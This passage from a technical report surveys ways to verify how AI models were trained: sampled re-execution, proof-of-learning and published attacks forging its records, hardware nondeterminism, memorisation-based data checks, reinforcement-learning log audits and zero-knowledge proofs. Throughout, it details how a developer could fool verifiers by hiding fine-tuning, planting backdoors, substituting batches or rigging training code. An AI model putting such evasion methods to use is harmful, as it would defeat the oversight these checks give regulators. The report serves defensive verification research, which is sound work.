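One per cent is also a generous assumption. Suppose the company disguised the 10-billion-token fine-tuning described in the first section as ordinary pretraining. It would fill 10 of the 10,000 segments. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, the verifier would have to repeat nearly 2,600 segments, or 26 per cent of the run. If only one segment were false, the verifier would have to repeat 95 per cent of the run for the same chance. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to proof-of-learning in *OPEN-1B*. They argue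 that it could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because a few data points are enough to plant one. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a developer that faked a large part of its run than one that changed a little of it.

### Forged records that passed

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to stop someone who has stolen a finished model from faking a training history for it. Their protocol is secure against this if faking the history takes at least as much computation as training the model did. When they tried to work backwards from the final weights to plausible earlier ones, each backward step took at least as much computation as an ordinary training step. They could not prove that no method takes less, so they offered the claim as a conjecture.

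Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published a counterexample within the year, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They used the same two networks on the same two sets of small photographs, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), and added ResNet-18 on ten classes of the larger ImageNet collection. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On CIFAR they let the verifier check either one segment per pass through the data or all three complete segments. To forge records, they altered the training data, which an attacker is free to do. When the forged segments were re-run, the errors were mostly smaller than those of an honest record, and the forgeries took less time to make than the original training, even on a much slower GPU. The forgeries also worked when the forger and the original developer used separate halves of the dataset, so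 comparing the two datasets would not have exposed them.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, accepted Zhang and colleagues' conclusion but disputed their evidence. The team included all seven people who proposed the original protocol. They could not get one of Zhang and colleagues' methods to work, and Zhang and colleagues' own test of it had produced larger errors than an honest record. The other methods worked only with long intervals and a loose tolerance. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had allowed a difference of 0.1 on a scale where 1 means an unrelated model. When Fang and colleagues cut both the interval and the tolerance by a factor of ten, the attack failed. They argued that the verifier should choose these settings and so could have stopped the attack.

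They then showed that the protocol had deeper problems. They identified three assumptions behind it and tested each on the two CIFAR tasks, using the original experiments' networks and settings.

*Reproducibility* is the assumption that repeating an honest training step gives a result within a known small distance of the original. Noise varies during training, so a fixed tolerance is too loose for some steps. If a recorded update is smaller than the tolerance, the verifier learns very little from the comparison. Fang and colleagues exploited this to build false records with almost no computation. The records passed even when the verifier repeated every update and set the tolerance at 0.008, less than a tenth of what Zhang and colleagues had allowed.

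Their repair makes the tolerance proportional to the size of the update. If g is the recorded update and g′ is the verifier's own, the verifier accepts the segment only if

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of the update and α is a constant. With α = 1, the gap between the two updates must be shorter than either of them, so their directions can differ by at most 60 degrees. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, including their own. They do not claim that it is the best possible rule, because nobody has a good enough model of hardware noise to prove that.

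*Representativeness* is the assumption that the segments the verifier repeats are typical of the ones it skips. Fang and colleagues let the verifier repeat the five largest updates in each pass. An attacker who knew this rule could make sure the largest updates were genuine, so that the verifier never checked the false ones. Jia and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and suggested checking more updates, adding some at random, or testing the model's performance from time to time. A random sample drawn after the developer has committed to its record is harder to prepare for, but the sampling arithmetic above still applies. How to choose a small set of segments whose correctness guarantees that of the rest is an open problem.

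*Cheapness* is the assumption that nobody can build a valid history ending in given weights with less computation than training took. Fang and colleagues failed to break it. They tested every example in the training data and found none that moved a separately started model closer to the target weights. Made-up data did not help either, because training on them worked against approaching the target. They believe that no method needing less computation exists at present, but proving this would require answers to unsolved questions about how neural networks learn. Meanwhile, they recommend that developers make a dated commitment to the data for every step, so that a forger has to invent all the data in advance, including the data for steps that the verifier never checks.

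These experiments tested whether a thief could fake a training history. A regulator has to worry about the developer, who has the real history and may be willing to spend a great deal of computing power on a false one. Making forgery computationally demanding therefore offers little protection. The regulator relies instead on Shavit's conjecture that a second legitimate transcript ending in the same weights is very hard to find, however much computing power the developer uses. Fang and colleagues provide some support for this at a small scale. When they trained ResNet-20 repeatedly and varied only the random choices, the final weight vectors were on average 71 units apart, although each was only about 55 units long. A developer that repeated its run on clean data would get a different model, so it could not present the new record as the old model's history.

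A dishonest developer could still keep most of its genuine record and falsify a few segments, for example by declaring data that produce nearly the same update as the data it used. How well a verifier can detect such substitutions depends on the data. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem.

The networks in these experiments were also tiny. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, and the invented company's model has roughly 370,000 times as many. Nobody has published a test of either the attacks or the repairs near that size, and finding the right tolerance for a large model would require new measurements.

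### Why two GPUs disagree

Most of these attacks depend on the tolerance, which the verifier needs only because GPUs don't repeat a long calculation exactly. The results vary because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

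Training a neural network involves enormous numbers of such sums. A GPU splits each one among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split the work differently because they vary in their number of computing units and amount of fast memory. A difference in the last digit of one sum changes the weights that the next step starts from, and over a long run these small differences grow into a different model.

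Software libraries offer a deterministic mode that forces a fixed order of operations. When Jia and colleagues used it with ResNet-20, the error in repeating the whole run fell from about 0.96 to 0.57, but training slowed considerably and accuracy dropped by more than a percentage point. The mode did not help with ResNet-50.

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A calculation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine. It is reproducible, in their strict sense, if it gives the same result to the last bit on any supported machine. Deterministic mode provides only determinism. Besides the order of sums, they describe several reasons why results differ between machines. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while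 NVIDIA's keep them by default. Each manufacturer's random number generator also produces a different sequence from the same seed.

### Removing the noise

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for two parties with different GPUs to get exactly the same weights. Both do the arithmetic with more digits than the final model needs and round the intermediate results. The GPUs' results differ in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. But when a result lies almost halfway between two rounded values, one GPU may round up and the other down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor follows the log only for them. An adjustable threshold for what counts as close keeps the log from becoming too large.

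Tests of the method used three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. The tests covered training ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The re-trained copies matched the originals exactly at 32-bit precision.

The method's main measured saving is in storage. Proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage to get a low error rate by comparing weights at every step, and its error rate would still not be zero. However, the method requires the developer to store the rounding log and compute with extra digits, for example in 64 bits to get a 32-bit result. Developers of large models usually train in 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory, so they would notice the extra time and memory this takes.

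If an honest repetition always gives the same bits, the verifier can also compare hashes instead of weights, so the developer can save fewer checkpoints. The invented company could hash its state every 10 steps but save only 10,000 full checkpoints, one every 100 steps, which takes 12 PB instead of 120 PB. When the verifier picks a 10-step segment, the company recreates the starting state by repeating the steps from the last saved checkpoint, and the verifier checks that its hash matches the committed one. Recreating the starting states for about 300 segments would take about 1.3 per cent of the run's computation, on top of the time it takes to hash 1.2 TB every 10 steps.

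### Settling a dispute by binary search

Srivastava and colleagues consider a small company that pays a larger one to fine-tune a model and later suspects that the provider added data, planted a backdoor or cut the training short. They call their scheme optimistic because the client accepts the provider's work unless someone challenges it. The client asks an auditor to repeat the training. If the auditor's final result differs from the provider's, a judge has to decide who is wrong without repeating the whole run.

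The procedure comes from a method for settling disputes on blockchains. The provider and the auditor each hash their weights at the same points in training and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the two roots match, the auditor got the same result at every point and the dispute is over. If they don't, the two parties compare the hashes one level down, follow a branch where they disagree, and continue until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where they agree on the earlier one and disagree on the later one. A judge then repeats only the training between those checkpoints to see whose result is correct.

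Each comparison halves the number of steps in question, so 20 comparisons are enough to find a single disputed step in a run of a million. In the invented company's run, one step takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which 100 GPUs could do in about a minute at their theoretical speed. A provider that refuses to reveal a hash within a set time fails the audit. The procedure also protects the provider, because an auditor who makes a false accusation loses when the judge repeats the disputed step.

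The procedure works only if honest parties get identical results. Otherwise their hashes would differ almost from the start, and the search would find a harmless rounding difference.

*Verde* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. After finding the disputed training step, it searches within that step for the first operation on which the parties disagree, such as one matrix multiplication, so the judge has to repeat only that operation. It also needs no rounding log, because a software library called RepOps makes every supported machine add numbers in the same order. RepOps covers the operations that the Llama family of language models needs. *Verde* has at least two providers do the same job, so it takes at least twice as much computing as the job alone. With RepOps, the total stays below ten times as much.

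A factor of two may be acceptable to a customer paying for a small fine-tuning job. It is much harder to accept for a pretraining run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, where the second provider would need a cluster as large as the first one's and a full copy of the training data. For a large run, the verifier would more likely replay a random sample of segments exactly and compare the hashes.

### How large the tests have been

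In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They designed its pretraining so that anyone can repeat a step and get exactly the same result, bit for bit, on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple's chips. They published the whole pretraining dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software for auditing a step.

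They used RepOps, from the same company, for the arithmetic. Where machines behave differently, RepOps makes them all match the least capable one. For example, it replaces numbers very close to zero with zero on every machine, because Apple's GPUs do. Its fixed order of addition is slower than the order a GPU would normally use.

They also had to make the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs. In ordinary training software, the order depends on how many GPUs are running, so an auditor with one machine would see different batches than the original cluster did. Open-1B's data form a single sequence that depends only on the random seed and the list of files. Adding or removing GPUs changes which GPU processes a piece of text but not when the text enters training. The GPUs also exchange results in a fixed order, which an auditor can repeat on one device.

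No single auditor is likely to repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues suggest that many volunteers each check a few steps. They say that one final hash then proves that the model was trained exactly as declared, but this holds only if honest auditors have checked every step. If volunteers picked steps at random and made as many checks as there are steps, about 37 per cent of the steps would go unchecked. The organisers would need to assign each step to several people, in case some of them lie.

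Liu and Sharma take a lower-overhead approach with their Training Witnesses. The developer records quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training, and the verifier occasionally asks it to replay part of the run. The verifier can raise the chance of catching a bad run. Liu and Sharma tested the method both with a full copy of the model on each GPU and with the model's weights split across GPUs, two common ways of dividing training, and they report minimal overhead for the developer. They have also set up a public leaderboard for runs certified this way, which gives researchers a reason to use the method even if no regulator asks them to.

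These tests show that exact or near-exact replay works for language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters when the developer plans for it from the start. They are weaker evidence about a developer that has already trained a large model with ordinary software. The invented company could not add a fixed order of arithmetic to a finished run, so its verifier would have to go back to allowing differences within a tolerance.

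Open-1B's audit covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, because the model samples its training text at random and, if it uses tools, may receive web pages or program outputs that have changed since. A verifier can check that the logged text and scores lead to the recorded update, but this doesn't show that the model wrote the text or that the grader gave those scores. To check that, the verifier would have to regenerate and regrade the text with the same seeds and exact arithmetic, using logged copies of any outside inputs.

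Repeating the grading would partly test the company's claim that its graders never saw the chain of thought. The verifier would run the grader on the logged input, without the chain of thought, and compare the score with the recorded one. A mismatch would suggest that the grader's original input was different. Matching scores would be weaker evidence for the company's claim, since many answers get the same score with or without the reasoning.

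The verifier also needs somewhere to do this work. A checkpoint of the invented company's model contains the full weights, which the company will not want to send to a regulator's computers, let alone a rival state's. But the verifier cannot trust results from the company's own machines. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They list building these clusters among the tasks remaining before states could rely on this kind of check.

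## Testing whether the declared data are the data used

Re-execution needs a cluster and covers only a few hundred segments of a large run. Even if the declared data lead to the recorded checkpoints, a different dataset might too, which worries a regulator more than the victim of a theft. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, and a way to rule out a second dataset. Their goal is what they call a proof of training data, meaning any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights.

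### Faithfulness and uniqueness

The developer gives the verifier its dataset, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier accepts or rejects them. With high probability, the procedure must accept an honest developer's submission and reject any false dataset that a developer could feasibly construct. Proof-of-learning has a weaker requirement, because it only has to defeat a forger who uses less computation than the original training took. Choi and colleagues set no such limit, so the procedure must reject a false account however much computation the developer uses, short of searches too large for any computer.

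A training transcript has to meet two conditions. It is faithful if training on the declared data produces the recorded checkpoints. It is unique if the developer cannot find another dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights. Re-execution tests only faithfulness. Suppose the invented company declares its almost finished weights as the random starting point, then reports a few real final steps on encyclopaedia articles. Every segment would pass a re-run, but the record would omit the 10 trillion tokens used before those steps. To get uniqueness, the verifier has to restrict which training runs count as acceptable.

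Like sampled re-execution, any practical version of this procedure will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few documents, so Choi and colleagues concentrate on lies about a substantial share of the data.

### The memorisation test

A language model that has just trained on a text predicts it a little better than similar text that it has never processed. Choi and colleagues measure this with a memorisation score. For a document d and a checkpoint W,

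M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

The held-out documents come from the same sources as the training data but stay out of training. Some texts, such as nursery rhymes, are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them, so the more useful quantity is the jump in the score from one checkpoint to the next:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 2.51 to 2.50 during a segment, while the loss on one document in that segment falls from 2.52 to 2.44. The document's score, which is the held-out loss minus the document's loss, rises from −0.01 to 0.06. In an honest run, the score peaks at the checkpoint right after that segment and then declines as the model trains on other text. If the developer made up the checkpoint or trained on something else, the declared documents will not show this peak.

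The same jumps give an estimate of how much declared data the developer secretly left out. The verifier computes the jumps for the held-out documents and finds the value that separates the lowest 10 per cent from the rest. By construction, 10 per cent of held-out documents fall below this mark. Documents that the model trained on rarely do. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of a segment, the skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so at least κ × 10 per cent of the declared documents should fall below the mark. Rearranged, this gives an upper limit on κ:

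κ ≤ λ = (share of declared documents below the mark) / (share of held-out documents below the mark)

Suppose 0.5 per cent of the declared documents in an honest segment fall below the mark. Then λ is 5 per cent, and the verifier can conclude that the developer skipped at most about 5 per cent of the segment. If the developer had skipped half, about 5.25 per cent would fall below the mark and λ would be 52.5 per cent. The verifier can use a high λ to choose which segments to re-run, but it does not prove cheating, since the model may memorise some texts poorly.

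### Why the seed and the order come first

Memorisation tests check faithfulness. For uniqueness, Choi and colleagues had to block two known ways of constructing a second training history for the same final weights. A forger can choose starting weights that are already close to the final ones. A forger who knows the current weights can also invent or reorder training examples so that the next update moves the weights in any direction they want.

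Their remedy is to compute the random seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here H is a hash function, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random generators then turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the documents, and the last documents in that order become the held-out set. Changing one character in one document gives a new seed, new starting weights and an unrelated order. The developer therefore has to settle the whole dataset before it knows what the weights will be when the model trains on any given batch, which makes it very hard to design a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. The verifier can recompute the seed from the document hashes alone, which take up about 320 gigabytes for the invented company's 10 billion documents.

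The verifier also has to check that the developer followed the order. It finds the median jump across the training data at a given checkpoint, then draws, say, 100 documents from the segment that the seed assigns to that checkpoint. If the developer used some other order, each document would have an even chance of exceeding the median, and the probability that 70 or more of the 100 would exceed it is about 4 in 100,000. The test works only if the developer saves at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

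If a company deletes a banned book from its data list after training, the shorter list produces a different seed. The starting weights and data order from that seed don't match the saved checkpoints.

The scheme still rests on an unproved argument about starting weights. Reordering the units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change its outputs, so every model has an enormous number of equivalent copies with different weights. Training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of them, so a forger who keeps drawing new seeds will practically never reach the one they need. This argument requires the copies to lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues did not prove. The argument fails for simple linear models, where training ends at nearly the same weights from any starting point.

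A developer could also get around the scheme with malicious code. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that overwrites the weights with ready-made values hidden in the data files. They suggest requiring separate pieces of code for the loss, the gradient and the update. The verifier would run each piece in isolation and check the gradient against its own calculation.

### What the tests caught

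Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and then simulated false records.

| False record | What they simulated | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | A switch to another run after the 9th checkpoint | A large jump in the weights, and no memorisation of data from before the switch |
| Invented checkpoints | Blends of the 5th and the final checkpoint | The missing memorisation peak, using 1% of the data |
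| Data left out | 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data skipped | The λ estimate, using 1% of the data |
| Data added | In one segment, 50% more web text or 5% more text in the form of computer code | A larger change in the weights, confirmed by re-execution |

Across 20 random seeds, the λ estimate separated honest segments from those with even 5 per cent of the data missing. Choi and colleagues also examined the Pythia models, whose makers published the exact order of their training data. The estimate was too loose to be useful on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, but worked at 410 million and 1 billion. Memorisation was also clearer in larger models. At 70 million parameters it faded towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but at 1 billion it was still visible in the last checkpoints using only 0.1 per cent of the data. These results are encouraging for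 the invented company's model, but it is a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested.

Added data are harder to find. The memorisation test detected none of the additions, because the verifier cannot compute a score for a document it does not know about. Re-execution detected them, even an addition of 1/32 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, provided the verifier picked the right segment. An unusually large change in the weights helps the verifier choose. A careful cheater would hide this sign by skipping as many declared documents as it adds, but the skipped documents would then raise λ.

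Random re-execution could catch the hidden fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens only by repeating about a quarter of the run. The tests that use less compute would help most if the company trained on those tokens in place of declared data, because λ would then be close to 100 per cent in each of the ten segments they fill. If the company trained on the declared data as well and spread the extra tokens evenly, each segment would contain only 0.1 per cent more text than declared, about a thirtieth of the smallest addition in the experiments. Replaying any one segment with exact arithmetic would expose the extra tokens, but replaying with a tolerance might not.

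The new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. For 1 per cent of the data, the verifier computes the loss four times: on the segment's documents at the checkpoints before and after it, and on held-out documents and random training documents at the later checkpoint. Each loss calculation takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1/3 × 1 per cent. Re-running suspicious segments takes more. For the invented company, 1.3 per cent is about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or nine days on 100 GPUs at their theoretical speed. The verifier would also have to read the weights from every checkpoint, about 4 PB for 10,000 checkpoints, which is several times more than re-executing a sample requires.

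Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect a copyrighted work or a backdoor planted with a few examples. It would also miss small direct edits to the weights. A developer might also temporarily use a lower learning rate than it declares, to shrink a suspicious change, or combine several tricks that the tests catch only when they are used separately. Nobody had tried these combinations when the paper appeared.

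The verifier needs the data, weights and code for all this, and few developers will hand them over. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) suggests a partial solution for a related test, which checks whether someone else's model derives from one's own. A developer could disclose part of its training transcript, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles in its data, and let a third party run the test on that part.

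### Can two datasets explain the same weights?

A training record would prove very little about data if a developer could always find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued that a developer often can. Each update follows the average gradient of a batch, and different examples can have nearly the same average, just as 1 and 5 have the same average as 2 and 4. A forger keeps the real checkpoints, draws many alternative batches that leave out the unwanted example, and declares the one whose gradient is closest to the original. Thudi and colleagues were concerned that a company asked to delete someone's data from a model could use a forged record to claim it had done so without changing the model's weights. They concluded that a training history cannot formally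 prove the absence of a data point, and that only an audit of the procedure can.

In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri used the method to answer claims that a model trained on a particular example. An outsider can support such a claim with a membership inference test, which predicts from the model's behaviour whether it trained on the example. The developer can reply with a forged log in which the example never appears. The team built valid logs of this kind for at least 98.8 per cent of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10. They could not do so for outliers, which have no close substitute in the rest of the data.

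These successes depend on how much error the verifier tolerates. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the earlier forgers had not compared their errors with ordinary hardware noise, and measured both on four networks. The networks had 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters and handled tables, images or text. In ordinary 32-bit training, honest repetitions differed from the original weights by no more than about 10⁻⁶. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, its error was at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large-model training, honest noise was much greater, but the forgery errors were still about 100 times larger than that noise.

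When the forger replaced a single example in a batch of 100 trained in bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise in honest training and sometimes ten times larger. In other settings it ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the noise, depending on the example and the stage of training. Forgeries worked best for examples the model already predicted well, since these have small gradients and hardly affect the update. In these experiments the forger also had to replace an example each time it came up, once per pass through the data, and one bad match would reveal the forgery.

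Suliman and colleagues conclude that a verifier who measures the noise carefully can detect existing forgeries. They also show that the tolerance is easy to get wrong. A verifier who measured noise of 10⁻⁸ on its own RTX 4090 and set the limit there would reject an honest record from a Tesla V100, because results from the two chips can differ by as much as 10⁻⁶. Baluta and colleagues had earlier proposed allowing no error, which requires either the developer's original hardware and software or the kind of exact arithmetic that Donaghy and colleagues used.

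Theory also suggests that different data would rarely produce the same gradient by accident. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how much of the space of possible data points would reproduce a given gradient to within a tolerance ε. Under mild assumptions, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 100, it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, ignoring constants. A forger might still find matching points by searching deliberately, but Dixit and colleagues argue that such points will look unlike natural data and that statistical tests on the declared batches could detect them. The analysis treats data as points in a continuous space, which fits images better than text.

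The evidence therefore suggests that a verifier can detect when a developer has replaced whole batches or more, but that the developer could hide a change to one document among thousands. A batch in the invented company's run holds about 10,000 documents, five times as many as the largest batch Suliman and colleagues tried, so swapping one document would change the update even less. The model also trained on each document only once, so the company would need only one good match. Nobody has tested forgeries on a language model of that size.

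Defences against forging limit the developer's choice of batch. Choi and colleagues' seed stops a forger from choosing which documents appear together. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a developer has deleted data, includes separate defences against the two published ways of finding a substitute batch, random search and nearest neighbours. These defences don't help if the developer never listed a document and secretly added it to one batch.

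An outsider can sometimes prove that a document was used in training without any record from the developer. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) describes three sound methods: recovering long passages from the model, watermarking the text, and planting a random canary. To plant a canary, a writer could pick one string at random from 1,000 candidates and hide it in her web page. If the model was not trained on her page, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it assigns that string a higher probability than the other 999. She has to plant the canary before the company downloads the page, and failing to detect it in the model does not prove that the company left her page out.

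### Data that do not exist before the run

In reinforcement learning, a developer cannot commit to the order of the training data in advance, because the model generates its answers during training. The answers in each round depend on the weights that the previous round produced, so by the time a batch exists, the developer knows which weights it will update. The seed was meant to keep a forger from knowing this. The developer could discard inconvenient answers or edit them to steer the next update. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning for this reason.

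Verification research has mostly focused on pretraining. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) chose this focus because the size of pretraining is sometimes a proxy for risk, but they noted that agreements may later have to cover post-training. Developers' newest claims about safe training, such as OpenAI's, already concern reinforcement learning.

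Some post-training does use fixed data. If the invented company fine-tunes its model on a finished set of example answers, it can derive a new seed from that set before it starts. Choi and colleagues allow a series of datasets to be handled this way, as long as each is too large for the developer to try every order. Akgül and colleagues publish the root hash of the fine-tuning data, a hash of the starting weights and, where the developer agrees to public sampling, the seed that decides which examples enter each step.

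Synthetic data can also be complete before training, but a commitment to the final dataset does not show how the data were selected. *SKT* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a teacher model attempts tasks and two automatic validators judge each attempt. The first attempt to pass both becomes training data, and the pipeline discards the failures. It records which teacher made each attempt, the outcome and the validators' verdicts. A verifier could use such a log to count the rejected attempts, but without their text it could not judge whether the validators had rejected them for the stated reasons.

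For reinforcement learning itself, the verifier needs the materials that produced the data as well as the data.

| Record | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Tasks and environments, with copies of any web pages or tool results | To give the model the same inputs again |
| The graders' code, weights and instructions | To score the same answers again |
| Every sampled answer, including unused ones, and the version of the weights that wrote it | To regenerate answers and detect selective deletion |
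| Random seeds for sampling | To get the same answer rather than another plausible one |
| Scores and the order of the batches | To repeat the update |

It can be hard to track which weights produced an answer because some systems, to save time, stop a round once enough answers are finished and carry the unfinished ones into the next. *RollVerify* (2026), a method for making this kind of training more accurate, notes that a single answer can then contain passages from several successive versions of the model. A log that names one version per answer would be wrong, and an honest company would fail the check when the verifier tried to regenerate the text.

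The tasks and graders do exist before reinforcement learning begins, so the company can commit to them and let a seed decide the order of the tasks. For the answers, Baker and colleagues suggest constraints on timing. At the invented company, each round could go as follows. The company sends the verifier a hash of the current weights, and the verifier replies with a fresh random number. The company derives its sampling seeds from that number, generates and grades the answers, and sends a hash of everything before updating the weights. Later the verifier picks some answers, regenerates and regrades them, and repeats some of the updates. The company could not have prepared the answers before it received the number, and it could not swap them after sending the hash. It also could not generate ten answers and log the most convenient one, since each logged answer has only one valid seed.

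This requires the verifier to take part during the run, and regenerating the answers requires either the exact arithmetic described earlier or a cryptographic proof that the model produced them. Baker and colleagues treat timing as one constraint among many and do not know which combination would be enough. They also suggest asking for the program that generated any synthetic data, comparing token frequencies with those expected for the declared type of data, and having a trusted model read samples for signs of manipulation.

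In Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma call a step invalid if repeating it with the recorded data does not produce the recorded next state. Short numerical summaries of the weights tie each state to the log. They argue that a developer who breaks this chain cannot limit the break to a few steps, so checking a small random sample would find it. If they are right, this would remove the main weakness of sampling. But a step still counts as valid if a substitute batch reproduces the genuine update within the tolerance, so forged data remain a problem.

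*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (November 2026) suggests that the model's answers may hold more evidence than the rest of the log. The researchers saved the answers (rollouts) from a reinforcement learning run that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on a set of maths problems. They then trained fresh copies of the base model only to predict those answers, without the scores or any intermediate checkpoint. Copies trained on the batches in chronological order followed the original learning curve. Copies trained on them in reverse order first approached the original run's final test score and then lost the gain. On two maths benchmarks, the reverse-order copies ended slightly farther from the original run's result than the base model they started from.

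A verifier could use this to test a log whose checkpoints are missing, by replaying the answers in the declared order and comparing the copy's test scores with the developer's. A shuffled or reversed log would give a different curve. However, the method can't check the graders' scores. The copies learned without them, so the curves could match well whatever scores the company wrote down. Checking the invented company's claim about what its graders saw would still require grading the answers again.

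## Proving training and serving by cryptography

To re-run a segment, a verifier needs the company's weights, its data and somewhere secure to keep them. With a cryptographic proof, the verifier needs none of these. The company does extra computation to produce a proof file, and anyone can check that file against commitments the company has already published. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the file reveals nothing else about the weights or the data. Researchers can now make such proofs for single replies from very large models and for small fine-tuning jobs, but not for a large pretraining run.

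### What a proof guarantees

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three properties that a proof system needs. Completeness means an honest developer can practically always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means a developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

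Soundness is a much stronger guarantee than sampled re-execution. The samples in the earlier examples left a 5 per cent chance of missing the false segments, whereas *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 1 in 10³¹. Figures like this assume that the developer cannot break the underlying hash function.

For one training step, the invented company would prove a statement like "We know old weights, a batch of data and new weights that match these three published commitments, and the declared training step turns the old weights into the new ones using that batch."

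### From a training step to a provable statement

The company begins by rewriting the step in whole numbers. GPUs round fractions as they go, but most proof systems need exact arithmetic, so the company multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds once. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 731. The proof system works modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. The company could use this to cheat. If the prime were 101, 60 + 50 would leave 9, and the company could pass off 9 as the true sum. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, but the sums inside a language model can get close to that, so the proof must also show that no number grows large enough to wrap around.

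Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication, both in running the model and in computing the gradient. Each entry in the resulting matrix is a long sum of products. Recomputing these sums would amount to re-executing the step, so the verifier checks them with the sumcheck protocol, which takes far less computation.

Suppose a sum has only four terms, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary. The company uses the formula f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, which gives each term when its two digits are put in for x and y. The terms are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the company claims that they add up to 9. It sends the verifier a formula for the sum over y with x left open, g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 7x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9, picks a random value for x, say 5, and works out that g(5) = 36. The company then sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 16y + 10, and the verifier checks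 that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 26 = 36. The verifier picks another random number, y = 4, and gets h(4) = 74. The last step is to check that f(5, 4) = 74.

If the company had claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a false g. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at the random x. The company would then have to keep lying until the final check exposed it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

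The final check requires the value of f at one point, which the verifier can't compute alone because f contains the secret weights. The company supplies that value, with a short proof that it agrees with the committed weights. The messages in an ordinary sumcheck leak some information about f, so zero-knowledge versions hide them.

Some operations are not sums or products, such as the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. For these, the company proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers. A number stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list them all. The company also uses sums and tables to prove the gradient and the weight update. Finally, it replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of its own earlier messages, whose values it cannot control. Anyone can later check the proof without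 talking to the company.

### Folding many steps into one

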